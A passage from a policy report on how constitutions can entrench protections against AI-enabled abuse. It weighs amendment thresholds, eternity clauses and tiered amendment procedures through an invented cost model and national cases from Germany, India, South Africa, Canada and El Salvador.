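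Ben's mistake was to consider only the next step, since under Anna's dictatorship he gets his way half the time. In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin study groups that look further ahead. In one of their examples, an elite rules an absolute monarchy. The elite and the middle class would both be better off under a constitutional monarchy. But a constitutional monarchy would give the middle class control over the next decision, and the middle class would choose full democracy, which the elite likes least. The elite therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

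Their general result is that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives people prefer to it are unstable. This holds if people are patient, foresee later changes correctly and don't have preferences that would make the group cycle through the same arrangements.

Foresight can protect a constitution, since a far-sighted Ben would refuse Anna's first proposal. In Gafni's computations with four and five voters, foresight also makes additional rules stable, including some that serve the voters better. But it can block useful changes too. Legislators who agree that an AI clause is outdated may still refuse to amend it if they fear that the next amendment will remove the clause. A drafter can reduce this fear by ensuring that a routine correction doesn't change the majority needed for repeal.

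Gafni also models insiders who choose how many people share power. A larger group makes fewer mistakes but has to divide the benefits of ruling among more people. When each member judges correctly 60 per cent of the time, a committee of 217 can be stable if those benefits make up 60 per cent of what members care about. If they make up 90 per cent, only a dictatorship or a tiny group is stable. Stable committees are also smaller when members are more accurate, because each extra vote then improves the group's decisions less. If AI greatly improved every decision-maker's judgement, insiders would have one less reason to share power.

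### A numerical illustration

The following model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. It adds up the costs of the two errors that a drafter wants to avoid:

Yearly loss = λc/g + μbL

The first term is the harm from outdated clauses. Clauses go out of date at a rate of λ per year, and each does harm c per year until someone repairs it. A needed repair passes with probability g in any year, so the average wait is 1/g years. The second term is the harm from abusive repeals. Attempts occur μ times a year, and each succeeds with probability b and does harm L if it succeeds.

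Let c = 1, μ = 0.1 and L = 50. Abusive attempts then occur once every ten years on average, and a successful one does as much damage as an outdated clause does in fifty years.

| | Simple majority | Two thirds | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a needed repair passes (g) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Chance that an abusive repeal passes (b) | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| The same chance under an AI advantage | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
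| **Loss if clauses age slowly (λ = 0.05)** | 1.6 | **0.6** | 2.5 |
| **Loss if clauses age fast (λ = 0.5)** | **2.5** | 5.1 | 25 |
| **Loss if clauses age slowly, under an AI advantage** | 2.35 | **1.75** | 3.5 |

In the slow case, a clause goes out of date every twenty years. A two-thirds majority is best because it blocks nearly all abusive repeals, and the occasional outdated clause does little harm. Under a simple majority, abuse alone causes a loss of 1.5 a year. Three quarters prevents slightly more abuse than two thirds, but it leaves an outdated clause in place for fifty years on average.

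In the fast case, a clause goes out of date every two years. Making repairs then matters more than preventing abuse, so simple majority is best. The two rules are equally good when λ is 0.175, or about one outdated clause every six years. The loss of 25 under the three-quarters rule means that 25 outdated clauses are in force at a time. In practice, courts would probably reinterpret some of them, or the country would replace its constitution, long before 25 had accumulated.

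The last case returns to slow ageing but gives someone an AI advantage: access to AI so much better than everyone else's that it changes who wins political contests. Suppose this raises an abusive repeal's chance of passing to the levels in the table. A two-thirds majority still has the lowest yearly loss, but that loss almost triples. An abusive attempt now has a 25 per cent chance of passing, while a needed repair has only a 10 per cent chance in a given year. The supermajority delays needed repairs as much as before, but it no longer favours them over abusive repeals.

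Raising the threshold further, from two thirds to three quarters, makes things worse in this example because it reduces the yearly loss from abuse by only 0.25 and adds 2 in delayed repairs. The advantage even slightly strengthens the case for a simple majority, which now becomes the better choice once a clause goes out of date every eight years.

These conclusions are sensitive to L. Without an AI advantage and with slow ageing, three quarters becomes better than two thirds once L exceeds about 1,300. Someone who thinks an abusive repeal could lead to permanent dictatorship might set L that high or much higher. Nobody can estimate L well, so two people who agree about everything else in the table may reasonably choose different majorities.

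### What the models leave out

Most of these models do not account well enough for polarization. The numerical illustration assumes that the threshold alone determines the chances of good and bad changes passing, but those chances also depend on the parties. If members vote according to who proposed an amendment, a supermajority requirement blocks useful and harmful proposals alike, as happened to the Greek AI clause. Barbera and Jackson's assumption that voters form their opinions independently also fails under party discipline, where a parliament of 300 may behave like three or four voters with very unequal weights.

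Millar-Sáez, Ormazábal and Astudillo (2026), in *Parliamentary Efficiency under Majority and Supermajority Rules*, simulate a parliament of 1,000 members with two disciplined parties and a varying number of independents chosen by lot. They measure efficiency by multiplying the percentage of proposals that pass by the average social benefit of those proposals. Only simple majority keeps efficiency high when the parties are nearly equal in size, but higher thresholds can improve it when one party dominates. The simulation covers ordinary legislation and does not include anything like an irreversible abuse, so it is better evidence of the harm from deadlock than of the benefit of protection.

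A constitution has to work both when parliament is evenly divided and when one party dominates it. A threshold that suits an evenly divided parliament may be too low when one party dominates, and the drafter cannot know which situation the next decades will bring.

People may also choose a poor rule even when they understand the trade-off. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* reports an experiment in which groups of five chose voting rules for 21 distributions of gains and losses from a change, each time before learning how much each member stood to gain or lose. When protecting a minority required a lopsided rule, participants leaned towards more balanced ones, and the minority got too little protection. A constitutional convention might make the same mistake with a safeguard that matters a great deal to a few people, such as journalists or dissidents under surveillance, and very little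 to everyone else.

Nearly all the models ignore the possibility that people will break the rules, and this is their most serious omission. The best threshold is irrelevant if officials falsify the count or ignore the result. Gafni points out that whoever controls ordinary decisions usually controls budgets, appointments and emergency measures, and can use even these lawful powers to make a supermajority requirement ineffective.

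People may also replace a constitution they cannot amend. The Articles of Confederation, the first US constitution, required all thirteen states to agree to an amendment. Its replacement took effect once nine states had ratified it. Unanimity was stable in Barbera and Jackson's sense, since nobody could change the rule by following it, but the states still replaced the Articles. The yearly-loss formula leaves out the risk of replacement.

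## Deciding whether to make some protections unamendable

An eternity clause forbids any amendment to a provision or principle, whatever the vote, while a unanimity rule still allows amendments that everyone supports. Norway's constitution of 1814 contains the oldest such clause still in force, a ban on amendments that contradict the constitution's principles or spirit. France adopted one in 1884 to prevent another return to monarchy.

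Unamendable clauses have become more common. Roznai (2017) reports in *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* that 17 per cent of the constitutions adopted between 1789 and 1944 had one, compared with 27 per cent of those adopted between 1945 and 1988 and 53 per cent of those adopted between 1989 and 2013. Many of these clauses protect the republic, democracy, basic rights or the national territory, and some protect an official religion or secularism. According to Suteu (2017), in *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making*, drafters in countries emerging from war or dictatorship often make presidential term limits unamendable too, to protect the political deal behind the constitution.

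When unamendable clauses are enforced, courts usually do it. Judges in Brazil, Turkey and the Czech Republic can annul an amendment that violates one. Michael Hein, a political scientist, collected 153 rulings by European courts on whether amendments were constitutional. But France's Constitutional Council held in 2003 that it has no power to review amendments, so the French clause depends on politicians respecting it.

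### Germany's written clause

Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' role in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 establishes democracy, federalism, the welfare state and the rule of law. The drafters remembered the Enabling Act of 1933, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament. Parliament had passed it by the two-thirds majority required for a constitutional amendment. The drafters wanted to ensure that nobody could abolish democracy and call it a lawful amendment, though they did not expect a clause to stop a coup.

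Two of the Federal Constitutional Court's main rulings on Article 79(3) concern surveillance. In 1968 parliament amended the article that protects private communications. The amendment allowed a law to provide that, when surveillance was meant to protect the state, the person concerned would never be told and bodies appointed by parliament would replace the courts. The European Court of Human Rights quotes this text in *Klass and Others v. Germany*, its 1978 judgment on the same law.

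The German court upheld the amendment in 1970 by five votes to three. According to *Klass and Others v. Germany*, it struck down only the part of the surveillance law that ruled out telling people they had been monitored even when doing so would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance. The dissenting judges, Geller, v. Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970), replied that the amendment's wording clearly allowed permanent secrecy and that the majority had saved the amendment by misreading it.

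In 1998 parliament amended Article 13, which protects the home, to let the police bug homes when investigating particularly serious crimes. The new text required suspicion based on specific facts, the lack of a reasonable alternative, a time limit and, except in emergencies, a warrant from three judges. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 March 2004* upheld this amendment too. The court reasoned that human dignity protects a core of private life, such as intimate conversations with family members, and that no public interest can justify intruding on it. The amendment was valid because it authorised only laws that respect this core. But the existing law did not fully respect it, and the court found several of its provisions unconstitutional. If the police unexpectedly record something within the core, they must stop listening, delete the recording and make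 no use of it. Two of the eight judges thought the amendment itself violated Article 79(3).

The clause therefore did not preserve the level of privacy that the Basic Law promised in 1949. Parliament lowered that level twice by amendment, and the court preserved a minimum. As of 2019, the court had not annulled any amendment under Article 79(3).

That minimum has kept up with technology because its terms are broad. Article 13 originally served to keep officials from entering homes. In 2004 the court held that it also covers devices that listen from outside, since otherwise new technology would undermine it. AI will raise harder cases. If software transcribed everything people said at home and deleted the intimate parts before any officer read them, a court would have to decide whether the software had already intruded on the core. Parliament could add protection by ordinary law if the judges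 protected too little, but not even a constitutional amendment could undo a ruling that protected too much.

### India's limit found by judges

India's 1950 constitution does not declare any of its provisions unamendable. Parliament can amend most of it with a two-thirds vote of the members voting in each house, as long as those in favour are also a majority of that house's total membership. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled by seven votes to six that no amendment may damage the constitution's "basic structure". The court reasoned that the power to amend a constitution does not include the power to destroy it.

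The court first used the doctrine against an amendment in 1975. A lower court had found Prime Minister Indira Gandhi guilty of electoral malpractice, and parliament, during a state of emergency, barred courts from hearing disputes over a prime minister's election. The Supreme Court annulled that provision, although it upheld her election on other grounds. In 1976 parliament declared that its amending power was unlimited and that no court could review an amendment. The court annulled this as well, in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980), because it considered a limited amending power part of the basic structure.

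In these cases, judges protected the constitution against a government that wanted to escape its limits. A 2015 case is more troubling because the judges were ruling on their own power. Parliament had voted almost unanimously for a commission that would give politicians and outsiders a say in choosing judges, and more than half the states had ratified the amendment. The court annulled it by four votes to one, which kept a system in which senior judges choose new ones. The majority considered this necessary for an independent judiciary.

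With a written clause, politicians know in advance what they may not amend. India's Supreme Court has never issued a complete list of protected features, so nobody knows the full extent of the limit until the judges have ruled. One benefit of this vagueness is that judges can respond to technological abuses that no drafter foresaw. For example, they could annul an amendment that let the ruling party's AI system decide who may vote, even if the constitution had no clause on AI. But this protection depends on the court staying independent.

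### The case for permanence

The best-known argument for unamendable protections comes from Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens' song but knows that it will make him steer towards them and die, so he has his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. Elster calls this precommitment, which means restricting one's future choices because one expects to choose badly. Voters may likewise know that after a deadly attack they would accept AI surveillance of everyone, and that the government would then use it to stay in power. They have reason to forbid such surveillance while they are calm, especially if they could not end it later.

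Elster himself became more sceptical in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he accepted that constitution-makers often want to bind others, such as political opponents, more than themselves.

Roznai argues from delegation, so the argument doesn't require anyone to be binding themselves. The people create the constitution and through it delegate the power to amend it to parliament or some other body. That body is the people's agent, and an agent cannot use its authority to destroy the source of that authority. Roznai infers that an amendment may not abolish the constitution, or remove its basic principles, since removing them would replace it with a different constitution. The argument therefore supports India's unwritten limit as well as Germany's written one.

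Roznai adds that even unamendable provisions are not eternal, since the people can still make a new constitution. His limits on amendments also loosen as the amendment procedure more closely resembles constitution-making by the people. Contiades and Fotiadou (2019) discuss this view in *Constitutional Resilience and Unamendability*. An amendment that a party rushes through parliament deserves more scrutiny than one that follows a long public debate and a referendum.

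This is a good argument that an amending power can have limits, but it is less useful for identifying them. Two people may agree that an amendment must not destroy the constitution and still disagree about whether a particular amendment does. The idea that the founders were "the people" can also be a fiction. Germans drafted the Basic Law under Allied occupation, and it was never put to a referendum, so it is odd to treat its drafters as the principal and a modern two-thirds majority as a mere agent.

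### Objections and replies

In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron rejects the comparison between constitutional entrenchment and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. Ulysses is one person who knows that his judgement will fail, whereas a society contains many people who disagree in good faith about what rights require. Those who later want to change a clause may have thought about it more carefully than its drafters did. Entrenchment also differs from the mast because judges have to decide what the clause means. This moves the decision from millions of voters to a handful of judges, who settle their own disagreements by majority vote.

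Waldron's argument is persuasive for most rights, because the losing side can try again at the next election. It is less persuasive for the provisions that make trying again possible. If an amendment abolishes elections, or lets the government read all its critics' messages, later citizens may never get to reopen the question. Waldron could reply that people also disagree about which provisions belong in this group, but that disagreement is a reason to keep the group small.

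Melissa Schwartzberg, in *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007), argues that democracies need to be able to correct their laws because lawmakers are fallible. She also points out that entrenchment moves change to the courts, where voters have less influence over it, rather than stopping it. The German and Indian cases support this, since judges in both countries have kept redefining what is permanent. A defender of eternity clauses can accept this and reply that moving the decision to judges is useful when the governing party would gain from making it.

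Albert calls eternity clauses "constitutional handcuffs". He accepts that constitutions should restrain citizens, but objects that an eternity clause gives them no way to remove the restraint. His objection resembles Thomas Jefferson's complaint that one generation has no right to bind the next. He would let citizens amend even the most important provisions, through a very demanding procedure with more than one vote.

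Roznai would say that the people can still change an unamendable clause by adopting a new constitution. Suteu, in *Eternity and the constitution*, finds this inadequate because courts go on enforcing a ranking of values that usually rests on no objective standard. In practice, a country that must replace its whole constitution to fix one outdated AI clause also opens every other protection to negotiation.

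Permanent clauses can also protect the wrong things. In 1861 the US Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states, but too few states ratified it. Albania's 1925 constitution made the republic unamendable. Three years later the president declared himself king, and his new constitution made the monarchy unamendable.

Suteu (2024), in *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy*, describes how unamendable clauses can reduce democratic competition. Turkey's constitution makes secularism and the indivisibility of the state unamendable, and its Constitutional Court has relied on these principles to ban Kurdish and Islamist parties. One study counted 27 party bans in Turkey between 1961 and 2019. In 2008 the court also annulled an amendment that would have let students wear headscarves at universities. Israel has no written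 eternity clause, but its Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a mainly Arab list from the 1965 election for not accepting Israel as an eternal Jewish state.

Established democracies have related problems. In 2009 Czech politicians from all sides agreed to hold an early election and passed a one-off constitutional amendment to allow it, by 172 votes to 9 in the lower house. One member, who would have lost the rest of his term, challenged the amendment, and the Constitutional Court annulled it under the country's eternity clause.

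Defenders can reply that these are faults of particular clauses and courts. *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* similarly judges entrenchment by its content, since constitutions entrench cultural traditions as well as rights and democratic procedures. A ban on abolishing elections leaves every party free to compete, while a ban on questioning the state's identity keeps some parties out. This reply is sound, but drafters who want to exclude their rivals are unlikely to choose what to entrench on this basis.

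### Egypt, Honduras and the wider record

Egypt's 2014 constitution allowed a president two four-year terms. Article 226 barred amendments to the rules on re-election unless they added guarantees. In 2019 parliament and voters in a referendum approved amendments that lengthened the term to six years, added two years to President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi's current term and gave him a special exception to run once more. Supporters argued that Article 226 protected the number of terms and not their length, but that does not explain how Sisi could have a third term. No court stopped the change. He won again in 2023 and can stay in office until 2030.

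The Honduran constitution of 1982 was even stricter. It banned presidents from ever serving again, made the ban unamendable and removed from office any official who proposed changing it. In 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he tried to hold a poll on calling a constituent assembly, which his opponents called a plan for re-election. The Supreme Court's constitutional chamber set the ban aside in 2015 at the request of a group of politicians, including a former president, ruling that it violated human rights such as freedom of expression. Congress, then led by Juan Orlando Hernández, had dismissed four of the chamber's five judges in 2012. Hernández was president by the time of the ruling, and he won a second term in a disputed election in 2017.

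The Honduran clause lost its effect without being amended, so a better amendment rule would not have protected it. Someone who controls the court can leave an eternity clause in the text and have the judges nullify it.

Portugal's revolutionary constitution of 1976 made collective ownership of the means of production unamendable, which fitted badly with joining the European Communities ten years later. In 1989 parliament got around this by amending the clause that listed the unamendable principles. Roznai thinks courts should treat every such eternity clause as unamendable itself, but nobody asked the Portuguese court to rule on the question. A drafter can avoid the doubt by stating in the clause that it cannot be amended either.

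Cross-national evidence on how long these clauses last is thin. Roznai counts how many countries adopt them but not how many later obey them. Comparing countries would be difficult anyway, because those that fear a particular abuse are more likely to forbid it permanently. The closest evidence concerns term limits in general. Versteeg and colleagues, in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), found that about a third of the presidents who reached their term limit since 2000 tried to stay in office. They tried to amend the constitution, replace it, or get judges to reinterpret it, and none simply ignored it. When they failed, it was usually because of broad public resistance, and courts seldom stopped them.

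Political culture may therefore account for much of the effect that people attribute to the clause. Contiades and Fotiadou observe that Germany, Greece, France and Portugal, where political elites drive amendments, all have eternity clauses, while Ireland and Denmark, where voters have the final say, have none.

### Which AI protections could be permanent

A permanent clause has to remain sound for as long as the constitution lasts, because nobody can amend it. If a clause goes out of date at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it is still sound after t years is e^(−λt). The slow-ageing clause in the earlier numerical illustration went out of date every twenty years on average. It has a 12 per cent chance of still being sound after 43 years, the average life of a democratic constitution. For a 90 per cent chance, a clause would have to go out of date less than once every 400 years on average.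 No one can measure such a rate in advance, but the calculation rules out making permanent any clause that depends on the current state of a technology.

Each of the four protections against AI-enabled abuse has a part that might meet this standard and a part that clearly does not:

| Protection | Part that might be permanent | Part that depends on changing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on mass surveillance | A core of private life that the state may never enter | Which databases the police may combine |
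| Human responsibility for force | A human being answers in court for the state's use of lethal force | Which weapons need approval for each strike |
| Dispersed control of AI | Nobody may hold public power that voters and courts cannot end | How much computing power one body may control |
| Fair elections | Regular free elections that can remove the government | How campaigns must label AI-generated material |

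No likely advance in AI would make honest citizens want to repeal a rule that a human being must answer in court for the state's use of lethal force. If weapons become so fast that nobody can approve each shot, the commander who deployed them can still answer for that decision. If AI becomes much better than soldiers at recognising civilians, the state can use it and the rule still applies. If a government claims that the AI system itself is responsible, the words "a human being" exclude that defence. The main danger is that a government could evade the rule, for example by naming a junior officer as responsible for ten thousand strikes that he had no means of checking. Judges would have to decide whether he was really responsible, but that is a question about people, of a kind that courts already handle.

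A permanent rule that no company or agency may control more than a fifth of the country's AI computing power works only if computing power is a good measure of how capable a system is. If someone finds a much more efficient method, a company with a twentieth of the computing power could have the strongest system and still comply. The rule could also block a useful defence, such as pooling the country's computers against an attack. A court can interpret "home" to cover a listening device outside, but it can't honestly read "a fifth" as "a half", so the government would have to obey a harmful rule, break the constitution or replace it. Such a limit may be worth having, but only where someone can revise it. Making it unamendable for a few years would reduce the risk but not remove it, since AI can change a great deal in that time.

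Open moral questions are also poor candidates for unamendable clauses. A clause permanently denying legal rights to every AI system would bind all later generations to one answer to a question that people have only begun to study. The Corwin Amendment shows the danger of such confidence. The risk would be greater if AI systems enforced the clause, because they might also stop people from replacing the constitution, which is the way out that Roznai relies on.

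Most countries will add AI protections by amending their existing constitutions, but on Roznai's theory an amendment cannot make itself unamendable, because only the people acting as constitution-makers can bind the amending power. France's 1884 clause was added by amendment and its rule has lasted, but later constitutions adopted it afresh. It may be safer to rely on principles that are already unamendable. For example, Greek courts could hold that some uses of AI violate the value of the human being, which no revision of the Greek constitution may alter. Article 9A, on personal data, has no such protection, so a future parliament could amend it even if the courts preserved a minimum of privacy on grounds of human dignity.

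## Giving different provisions different amendment procedures

Some protections are too important for the ordinary amendment procedure but too uncertain to make permanent. A drafter can give these a harder procedure of their own, which lawyers call tiered amendment. Böckenförde describes three tiers in Jamaica's constitution. An absolute majority of both houses can amend some provisions, others need two thirds of both houses, and the most protected also need a referendum.

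### South Africa: tiers by importance

Section 74 of South Africa's 1996 constitution assigns amendment procedures to provisions mainly by their importance. Amendments must pass the 400-member National Assembly, and some must also pass the National Council of Provinces, where each of the nine provinces has one vote.

| What the amendment changes | National Assembly | Council of Provinces |
|---|---|---|
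| Section 1 and the rule that protects it | 75 per cent (300 members) | Six provinces |
| Bill of Rights | Two thirds (267 members) | Six provinces |
| Provisions on the provinces or the Council | Two thirds | Six provinces |
| Everything else | Two thirds | No vote |

Section 1 contains the state's founding values, including human dignity, non-racialism, the rule of law and regular multi-party elections. The right to privacy is in the Bill of Rights, so weakening it takes 33 fewer votes in the Assembly than weakening the founding values.

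Those 33 votes mattered in 2004, when the African National Congress won 279 seats, enough for every tier except the highest. In 2024 it won 159 and could not amend anything alone. Because party systems change in this way, *Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau 2018) advises against making the size of the majority the only difference between tiers.

### Canada: tiers by who is affected

Part V of Canada's Constitution Act, 1982 asks whose interests an amendment touches and requires their consent.

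| Procedure | Who must agree | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Both houses of Parliament and all ten provinces | The monarchy, the Supreme Court's composition, nationwide rules on English and French, each province's guaranteed minimum of Commons seats, Part V itself |
| General | Both houses and seven provinces with at least half the population | Anything without its own procedure, including most of the Charter of Rights |
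| Some provinces | Both houses and each province concerned | Provincial boundaries, language use within a province |
| Parliament alone | Both houses, by ordinary law | The federal executive and the two houses, except for matters listed elsewhere |
| Province alone | The provincial legislature, by ordinary law | The province's own constitution |

The Senate can only delay an amendment that needs provincial agreement, because the House of Commons can override it after 180 days. Under the general procedure, up to three provinces can opt out of an amendment that reduces their powers.

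Canada's tiers have worked differently in practice. Parliament and Quebec used the some-provinces procedure in 1997 to reorganise the province's religious school boards. The general procedure has produced one amendment, in 1983, and the unanimity procedure has produced none. The Meech Lake Accord of 1987 combined changes from several tiers, so the whole package needed approval from all ten provinces, and it failed when two did not approve it in time. A country that wants to update an AI clause should avoid combining the update with changes from a higher tier.

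### The argument for tiers

Dixon and Landau start from the fact that a constitution contains very different kinds of provision. A formula for sharing tax revenue may need correcting every few years. A rule on how judges are chosen rarely does, but governments that want to escape control often target it. A single amendment procedure of moderate difficulty can make the tax formula too hard to change while leaving the rule on judges too easy to change.

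Dixon and Landau recommend an easy amendment procedure for most of the constitution. Legislators can then correct mistakes and overrule judicial interpretations they dislike, which gives them less reason to pack the courts or replace the constitution. They recommend a harder procedure for what they call the "democratic minimum core", meaning whatever competitive elections depend on, such as free speech, independent courts and presidential term limits.

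The earlier numerical illustration, which uses invented figures, shows the possible gain from giving clauses different thresholds. With one clause that ages slowly, one that ages fast, and no AI advantage, the yearly loss is 4.1 if both require a simple majority and 5.7 if both require two thirds. Requiring two thirds for the slow clause and a simple majority for the fast one reduces the loss to 3.1.

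That calculation assumes that everyone agrees which clause an amendment affects and that someone enforces the procedure for that clause. Dixon and Landau accept that enforcement is often poor. They expect tiers to slow some attacks on democracy and deter others. Their evidence is a set of national cases, not a statistical comparison.

### Disputes, erosion and self-interest

When some amendment procedures are easier than others, politicians have a reason to argue that their proposal falls under an easier one. Canada's federal government wanted to use ordinary law to set fixed terms for senators and hold advisory elections for Senate seats. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that both changes needed the consent of at least seven provinces, and that abolishing the Senate would need the consent of all ten.

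An independent court can settle disputes over which procedure applies, but a captured court can make the tiers useless. Ecuador's constitution requires its Constitutional Court to decide which procedure each amendment must follow. In 2014 the court let President Rafael Correa's proposal to abolish term limits use the easiest procedure, which avoided a referendum. It reasoned in part that abolition expanded the rights of voters and candidates. When Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, sought to restore the limits, the court might have ruled that this restricted rights and so needed the approval of a constituent assembly. Moreno called a referendum before the court could rule, and voters restored the limits in 2018.

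The public can sometimes enforce a stricter amendment procedure through protest. Paraguay's constitution allows changes to the length of a president's term only through a constituent assembly. In 2017 the Senate nevertheless approved an ordinary amendment to allow presidential re-election, and the lower house rejected it after mass protests.

A series of small changes is harder to stop, because each may belong in the lower tier. Albert (2020) notes in *Constitutional Amendment in Constitutional Democracies* that a constitution can lose its core commitments gradually as well as suddenly. Hungary's government defended its changes to courts and elections by pointing out that each existed in other democracies. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, whose work Dixon and Landau use, replied that the combination made the ruling party very hard to remove. An AI protection could erode the same way.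 Parliament might exempt border police from inspection, then private contractors, then any system used in an investigation, which together would leave almost nothing open to inspection.

Dixon and Landau therefore suggest describing the top tier in both broad and specific terms. Broad terms, such as "the independence of the courts", let judges consider the combined effect, but they also give judges more power and give citizens a less definite rule to rally around than a ban on a third term.

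Drafters can also misuse the top tier to protect themselves. Niger and Ghana granted immunity for past crimes and made it unamendable. Albert presents this as a way to end conflict, and a settlement may have required it, but those who benefited had an interest in making it permanent. A company that helped write an AI clause might similarly ask for its licence to be protected in the top tier.

Honest drafters can also put too many provisions in the top tier, which makes the constitution as a whole more rigid. Ecuador's constitution, for example, contains an unusually long list of rights and requires a constituent assembly for any amendment that restricts one.

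### Protecting the amendment rule itself

A smaller majority can get around a stricter amendment procedure if it has the power to abolish that procedure. Suppose that repealing a surveillance limit takes three quarters of parliament, but changing the amendment rule takes only two thirds. A party with 70 per cent of the seats can lower the three-quarters requirement and then repeal the limit. California's old rule on school bonds had the same weakness, and Hungary's governing party removed a four-fifths requirement by a two-thirds vote in 2010.

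Double entrenchment prevents this by requiring the hardest procedure in the amendment rule for changes to the rule itself. South Africa's 75 per cent requirement also applies to changes to the subsection that creates it, and Canada requires unanimity for any change to Part V.

### El Salvador, 2024 to 2026

El Salvador's 1983 constitution lacked this protection. Under Article 248, half the members of the Legislative Assembly plus one had to approve an amendment, and two thirds of the next Assembly had to ratify it after an election. The article prohibited amendments to the form of government, the national territory and alternation in the presidency, but not to the amendment procedure itself. El Salvador Now's *Article on constitution reform is unamendable clause according to specialists* (2024) reported that some lawyers argued the procedure was unamendable by implication.

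El Salvador's President Nayib Bukele won a second term on 4 February 2024, and his party, New Ideas, won 54 of the 60 seats in the incoming Assembly. The outgoing 84-member Assembly held its last session on 29 April and approved a second route for amendments with 66 votes, according to International IDEA's *Congress approves change to procedure for constitutional amendments* (2024). Under this route, an Assembly could ratify amendments it had itself approved, by a three-quarters vote.

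Ana Figueroa, a New Ideas deputy, said the change added "one more lock" (El Salvador in English, *El Salvador Congress amended Constitution Article 248 for enhanced legislative efficiency*, 2024). The new route's three-quarters threshold is higher than the old route's two thirds, but the new route removed the election between the votes. Adding up the thresholds as Tsebelis does gives about 1.17 for the old route and 0.75 for the new one.

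The timing also deprived voters of a say on the change. Gressier (2025), in *With a Stroke of the Pen, Bukele Rewrites Constitution to Allow Changes*, reports that neither Bukele nor his party had mentioned it during the campaign. In 2017 the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber had ruled that an Assembly must approve amendments at least six months before its term ends. The Assembly passed this one in the final days of its term, without study or public comment.

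The new Assembly ratified the change on 29 January 2025, by 57 votes to 3. The ruling party argued that it needed tools to respond to a rapidly changing world, according to El Salvador Now's *El Salvador Congress ratifies reform for fast track changes to Constitution* (2025). People make the same argument for easier amendment in response to technological change, and it can be sound for technical provisions, but the ruling party used it to justify an easier route for every amendable provision.

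On 31 July 2025 the Assembly used that route to allow indefinite presidential re-election. The package also lengthened presidential terms from five years to six, abolished run-off elections and brought the end of Bukele's term forward to 2027, as International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) describes. It passed by 57 votes to 3. The Assembly approved it in one session and ratified it in another a few hours later that night, according to El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025).

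*Demanda de Inconstitucionalidad* (Ortiz Menjivar and Menjívar Herrera, 2025) asked the Constitutional Chamber to annul the package because Article 248 still prohibited amendments on presidential alternation. But the Assembly had replaced the chamber's judges in 2021, and the new judges had already allowed Bukele to seek immediate re-election.

The Assembly has continued to use the faster route. On 17 March 2026 it approved an amendment to lift the constitution's ban on life sentences for murderers, rapists and terrorists, and sent it to the same Assembly for ratification (Asamblea Legislativa de El Salvador, *Acuerdo de Reforma Constitucional N° 6*, 2026).

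Double entrenchment based only on a larger majority would not have saved Article 248. The change received 79 per cent of the votes in the old Assembly and 95 per cent in the new one, so even a three-quarters requirement in both would not have stopped it. The old procedure was valuable because it required an election before ratification. Ratification of the July 2025 package would have had to wait until after the 2027 election, and Salvadorans could have chosen the next Assembly knowing it would decide on the package. They might well have supported Bukele anyway. Drafters should protect the amendment rule by requiring an approval that the current majority does not already control.

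### Sorting five AI provisions

Imagine a constitution in which ordinary amendments need three fifths of one parliament. Top-tier amendments need two thirds of two successive parliaments, with an election in between, and the amendment rule itself is in the top tier. A drafter might sort five AI provisions as follows:

| Provision | Place | Needed for a change |
|---|---|---|
| A human being answers in court for the state's use of lethal force | Top tier | Two thirds of two parliaments |
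| Nobody may run the state's AI systems unless an independent body can inspect and stop them | Top tier | Two thirds of two parliaments |
| How parliament appoints and funds the inspectors | Ordinary tier | Three fifths of one parliament |
| Which databases the police may not combine without a warrant | Ordinary tier to shorten the list, statute to lengthen it | Three fifths to remove a database, a simple majority to add one |
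| How much computing power makes a system subject to registration | Statute | A simple majority |

The rule on lethal force belongs in the top tier because it does not depend on how weapons work and because a government planning to use force against its own citizens would want to remove it. Some drafters would make it unamendable, but the top tier leaves a way to correct the wording if it turns out badly.

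The rule on inspection restrains the people who run the state. They are most likely to attack it when they are popular and hold a large majority, so the intervening election is especially useful. The rule also has to be broad, because a government could escape inspection in many ways.

The rules for appointing and funding the inspectors will probably need correction, because countries have little experience with such bodies. But leaving these rules to statute would let any governing majority replace the inspectors. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had a similar weakness, because a simple majority in the Bundestag could change the law that governed it (Abebe, Bisarya and colleagues, 2025, *Annual Review of Constitution-Building*). In 2024, Germany amended its constitution to protect the court better.

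The list of databases will need frequent additions as the police collect new kinds of data, and an addition doesn't reduce citizens' privacy. Removals are more dangerous, so they need opposition votes. Ecuador's experience shows the risk of making the procedure depend on whether an amendment expands or restricts rights. A list largely avoids that risk because anyone can see whether a database has been added or removed.

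The registration threshold and the legal definition of an AI system should be in a statute because, like the fast-ageing clause in the earlier illustration, they will need frequent amendment.

A hostile majority could still defeat a top-tier principle without amending it, by setting the threshold so high that no system needed registration or defining AI so narrowly that the inspectors had nothing to inspect. The constitution should therefore let courts strike down statutes that defeat a top-tier principle. It should also let them require the top-tier procedure for an ordinary amendment with the same effect, such as one that cut the inspectors' budget to almost nothing.

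## Wording protections so that they outlast the technology

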